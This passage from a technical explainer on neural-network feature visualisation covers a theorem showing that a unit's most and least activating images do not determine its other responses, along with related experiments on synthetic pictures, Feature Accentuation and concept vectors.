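The figure of two thirds therefore can't be applied to filters. A filter halfway up the network has fewer layers beneath it, and only the part of the image within its receptive field affects any one activation. If the scores rose near the class outputs because optimisation controls the nearest layers most tightly, a filter's picture might show the same rise just below the filter and little agreement further down. This is a guess, but it could be tested. The same concern still applies to filters, because the optimisation rewards a high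 activation in the target and doesn't require the earlier layers to behave as they do for photographs.

The check can only suggest an explanation for why people did better with photographs, because the experiments with people used units inside the network, while the check used the network's outputs.

### Two functions with the same extremes

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a theorem that applies to both filters and class outputs. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns an activation to every possible image. The theorem concerns how well someone could predict f for a new image if they knew the images with the highest and lowest activations, and both values. This is a generous assumption, since a real search may find only a local peak.

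Guessing the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest values is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no method that uses the two images is guaranteed to do better for neural networks in general. For any prediction method and any unit that isn't constant, another possible unit has the same two extremes, and the method's prediction for it is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

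The proof needs only two simple functions. Let x be the share of a cat that is visible in a picture, from 0 to 1, and let A and B be two units:

```
activation
1.00 |                 B   B   B   B   *
0.75 |             B               A
0.50 |         B               A
0.25 |     B               A
0.00 | *   A   A   A   A
       0               0.5             1
                share of cat visible
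```

The stars mark points where units A and B have the same activation, 0 for an empty picture and 1 for a whole cat. When half a cat is visible, A is at 0 and B is at 1, so any single prediction for that picture is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. We can't even predict whether the activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

A behaves somewhat like an object-level feature, and B like a part-level feature for which a head is enough. The pictures that activate A and B most strongly could be identical, because the two differ only in their responses to intermediate pictures.

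### When the extremes are enough

Knowing more about a function can help, but it has to be a great deal more. This table summarises what the two extremes guarantee:

| What is known about the function | What can be predicted from its extremes |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is a network that fits its training data as well as possible | Nothing better than the midpoint |
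| It consists of straight pieces, or never changes direction | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | Errors of a quarter of the range remain possible |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | Whether an activation is high or low, if the limit is small enough |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | Every value in some cases, nothing useful in others |
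| It is a straight line in one input, or constant | Every value |

The limit on steepness is the most interesting case for real networks. A and B both rise with a slope of 2. If the slope could never exceed 1, only a straight line would fit the two extremes, so they would determine every value in between. Adversarial examples show that ordinary networks are much steeper than this. Adversarial training tends to reduce the steepness, and in the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues it also made synthetic pictures more helpful to people. That result is consistent with the theorem, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one network.

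Weighted sums show that even very simple units can share their extremes. Suppose the inputs are the amount of wheel and the amount of grass in a picture. One unit responds to wheels, and the other is active unless grass suppresses it:

| Picture | Responds to wheels | Suppressed by grass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel, no grass | 1 | 1 |
| Grass, no wheel | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel on grass | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows could serve as the most and least exciting pictures for both units, and only the third distinguishes them. (In this example and the previous one, some extremes are ties. A very slight slope would break the ties and hardly change the other values.)

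For weighted sums, the difficulty comes from limiting each input separately. Geirhos and colleagues note that without such limits the best input is proportional to the weights, and that a regulariser could have a similar effect. This is why a first-layer filter is easy to read. Its most exciting patch of a given norm is a picture of its weights, and the highest and lowest activations give the weights' scale and the bias. Together these fully determine the filter before the rectifier, but deeper filters can't be read this directly.

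### Worst cases and trained filters

The theorem guarantees that almost every unit has a misleading counterpart, but not that training ever produces one. It also measures a prediction by its largest error on any single image, including every possible pattern of static, so a prediction could be right for nearly all photographs and still fail.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that this is a worst-case analysis, but they argue that the counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. A and B also differ by half the range on average, so the error isn't confined to one odd input. How often ordinary training leads to such functions is still unknown. The researchers changed a network's visualisations while barely affecting its accuracy, which shows that working networks can contain units with misleading pictures, but not that such units arise on their own.

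The experiments on people give some idea of how regular trained filters are. Synthetic pictures clearly helped Borowski and colleagues' participants, which would be surprising if the pictures contained no usable information. Geirhos and colleagues reply that the theorem allows people's guesses to be right for particular units, but that nobody knows beforehand which ones. This is correct, though a researcher can find out by measuring a unit's responses to photographs. A more telling result is that accuracy with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs. These photographs produce responses nearer the middle of a unit's range, and under the theorem, knowing the extremes guarantees nothing about the middle.

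If simpler functions are easier to predict, people should do better on units that behave more like weighted sums. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units in GoogLeNet for which they had human scores. They started from the 20 photographs that most activated each unit, ran the optimisation for 512 steps and measured the angle between successive gradients. A weighted sum has the same gradient everywhere, so this angle would be zero.

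Units with smaller angles at the start of the optimisation were easier for people, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The link weakened when later steps were included. A second measure, how far the optimisation strayed from a straight path, had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.02). The paper describes this evidence as very preliminary, which seems right.

Even realistic pictures that activate a feature strongly, and about equally, can differ enough in subject to suggest quite different names for it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues sampled pictures for one feature of DINOv3 while pulling them increasingly strongly towards a fixed text description. The subjects of the pictures changed markedly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18.

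### Pictures that do well on the check

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a method that scores much better on a version of the check. It starts from a photograph x0 instead of noise and maximises

```
a(x) − λ × ‖h(x) − h(x0)‖
```

where a(x) is the target's activation and h(x) is the list of activations in an earlier layer. The penalty keeps the altered photograph close to the original as the network represents it, rather than pixel by pixel. Penalising differences in pixels produced only faint patterns, and using a very late layer let new objects appear all over the image.

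The researchers also averaged Pearson's correlation, which compares the activations themselves instead of their ranks, over all layers. Ordinary synthetic pictures of a class again correlated only weakly with its photographs. The altered photographs correlated more strongly with real ones than the real ones did with each other. A moderate penalty (λ) worked best. Without the penalty, the activations became more like those of ordinary synthetic pictures, while a very strong penalty gave good scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers.

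Much of this success follows from the setup, because an unaltered photograph of the right class would also pass the check, and the penalty keeps the new image near its starting point. The new images may score higher than real photographs simply because exaggerating a class's typical features brings an image closer to the class average.

Even if the network processes a synthetic picture as it does photographs, the picture isn't necessarily a correct explanation. When the researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to increase the network's "school bus" output, the image changed a great deal, although nothing in the original had activated that output. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore add a mask that hides changes in regions that contributed little to the original activation. They also warn that realistic images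 aren't automatically good explanations, and that keeping close to the photograph may make it harder to find spurious features.

In a small test, people saw an explanation of why a photograph excited a feature, then chose which of two similar photographs also excited it. The test used photographs unlike the feature's top images, where ordinary examples should help least.

| Explanation | Correct | Features for which it worked best |
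| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| Top photographs | 55.9% | 14 |
| Altered photograph | 58.4% | 22 |

The researchers report a significant advantage for their method (p = 0.021), but the ranking is far from secure. The averages have standard errors of about 5 points, twice the gap between the last two rows, and more features had their best result with no explanation than with top photographs.

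The check would need to be modified for VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues designed to match the activations of real images. For ResNet-50, matching only the outputs of the first and last blocks was enough to produce good pictures. High scores in those layers would show that the optimisation had worked, so the informative scores would come from layers it hadn't matched. Comparing activations position by position could also lower VITAL's scores because it doesn't fix where they occur in a feature map.

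### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend synthetic pictures for exploring a network, but not for confirming what a unit does, and they ask anyone who proposes a new method to run the check. If researchers had taken the first picture of GoogLeNet's fur unit as confirmation, they would have concluded that the unit detects dog heads.

They also advise always showing dataset images beside synthetic ones, as Olah and colleagues had done. *Probing the Probes* (2025) follows this practice for concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that stand for labelled concepts such as "boat" or "horse". To make a picture for a direction v, the researchers maximise

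```
(f(x) · v) / ‖f(x)‖
```

where f(x) is the list of activations. Dividing by its norm means that an image has to produce activations in the right proportions, not just large ones. The pictures for six concepts looked consistent with the photographs that best matched each vector.

Such agreement makes it less likely that a picture is an accident of the optimisation, but both kinds of image come from the top of the activation range. The theorem's argument also applies to top photographs, even though they would easily pass the check because they are photographs. Two units can share their ten most exciting images and respond differently to slightly less exciting ones. Photographs sampled from the whole range are more useful here because they provide actual activations in the middle, where A and B differ.
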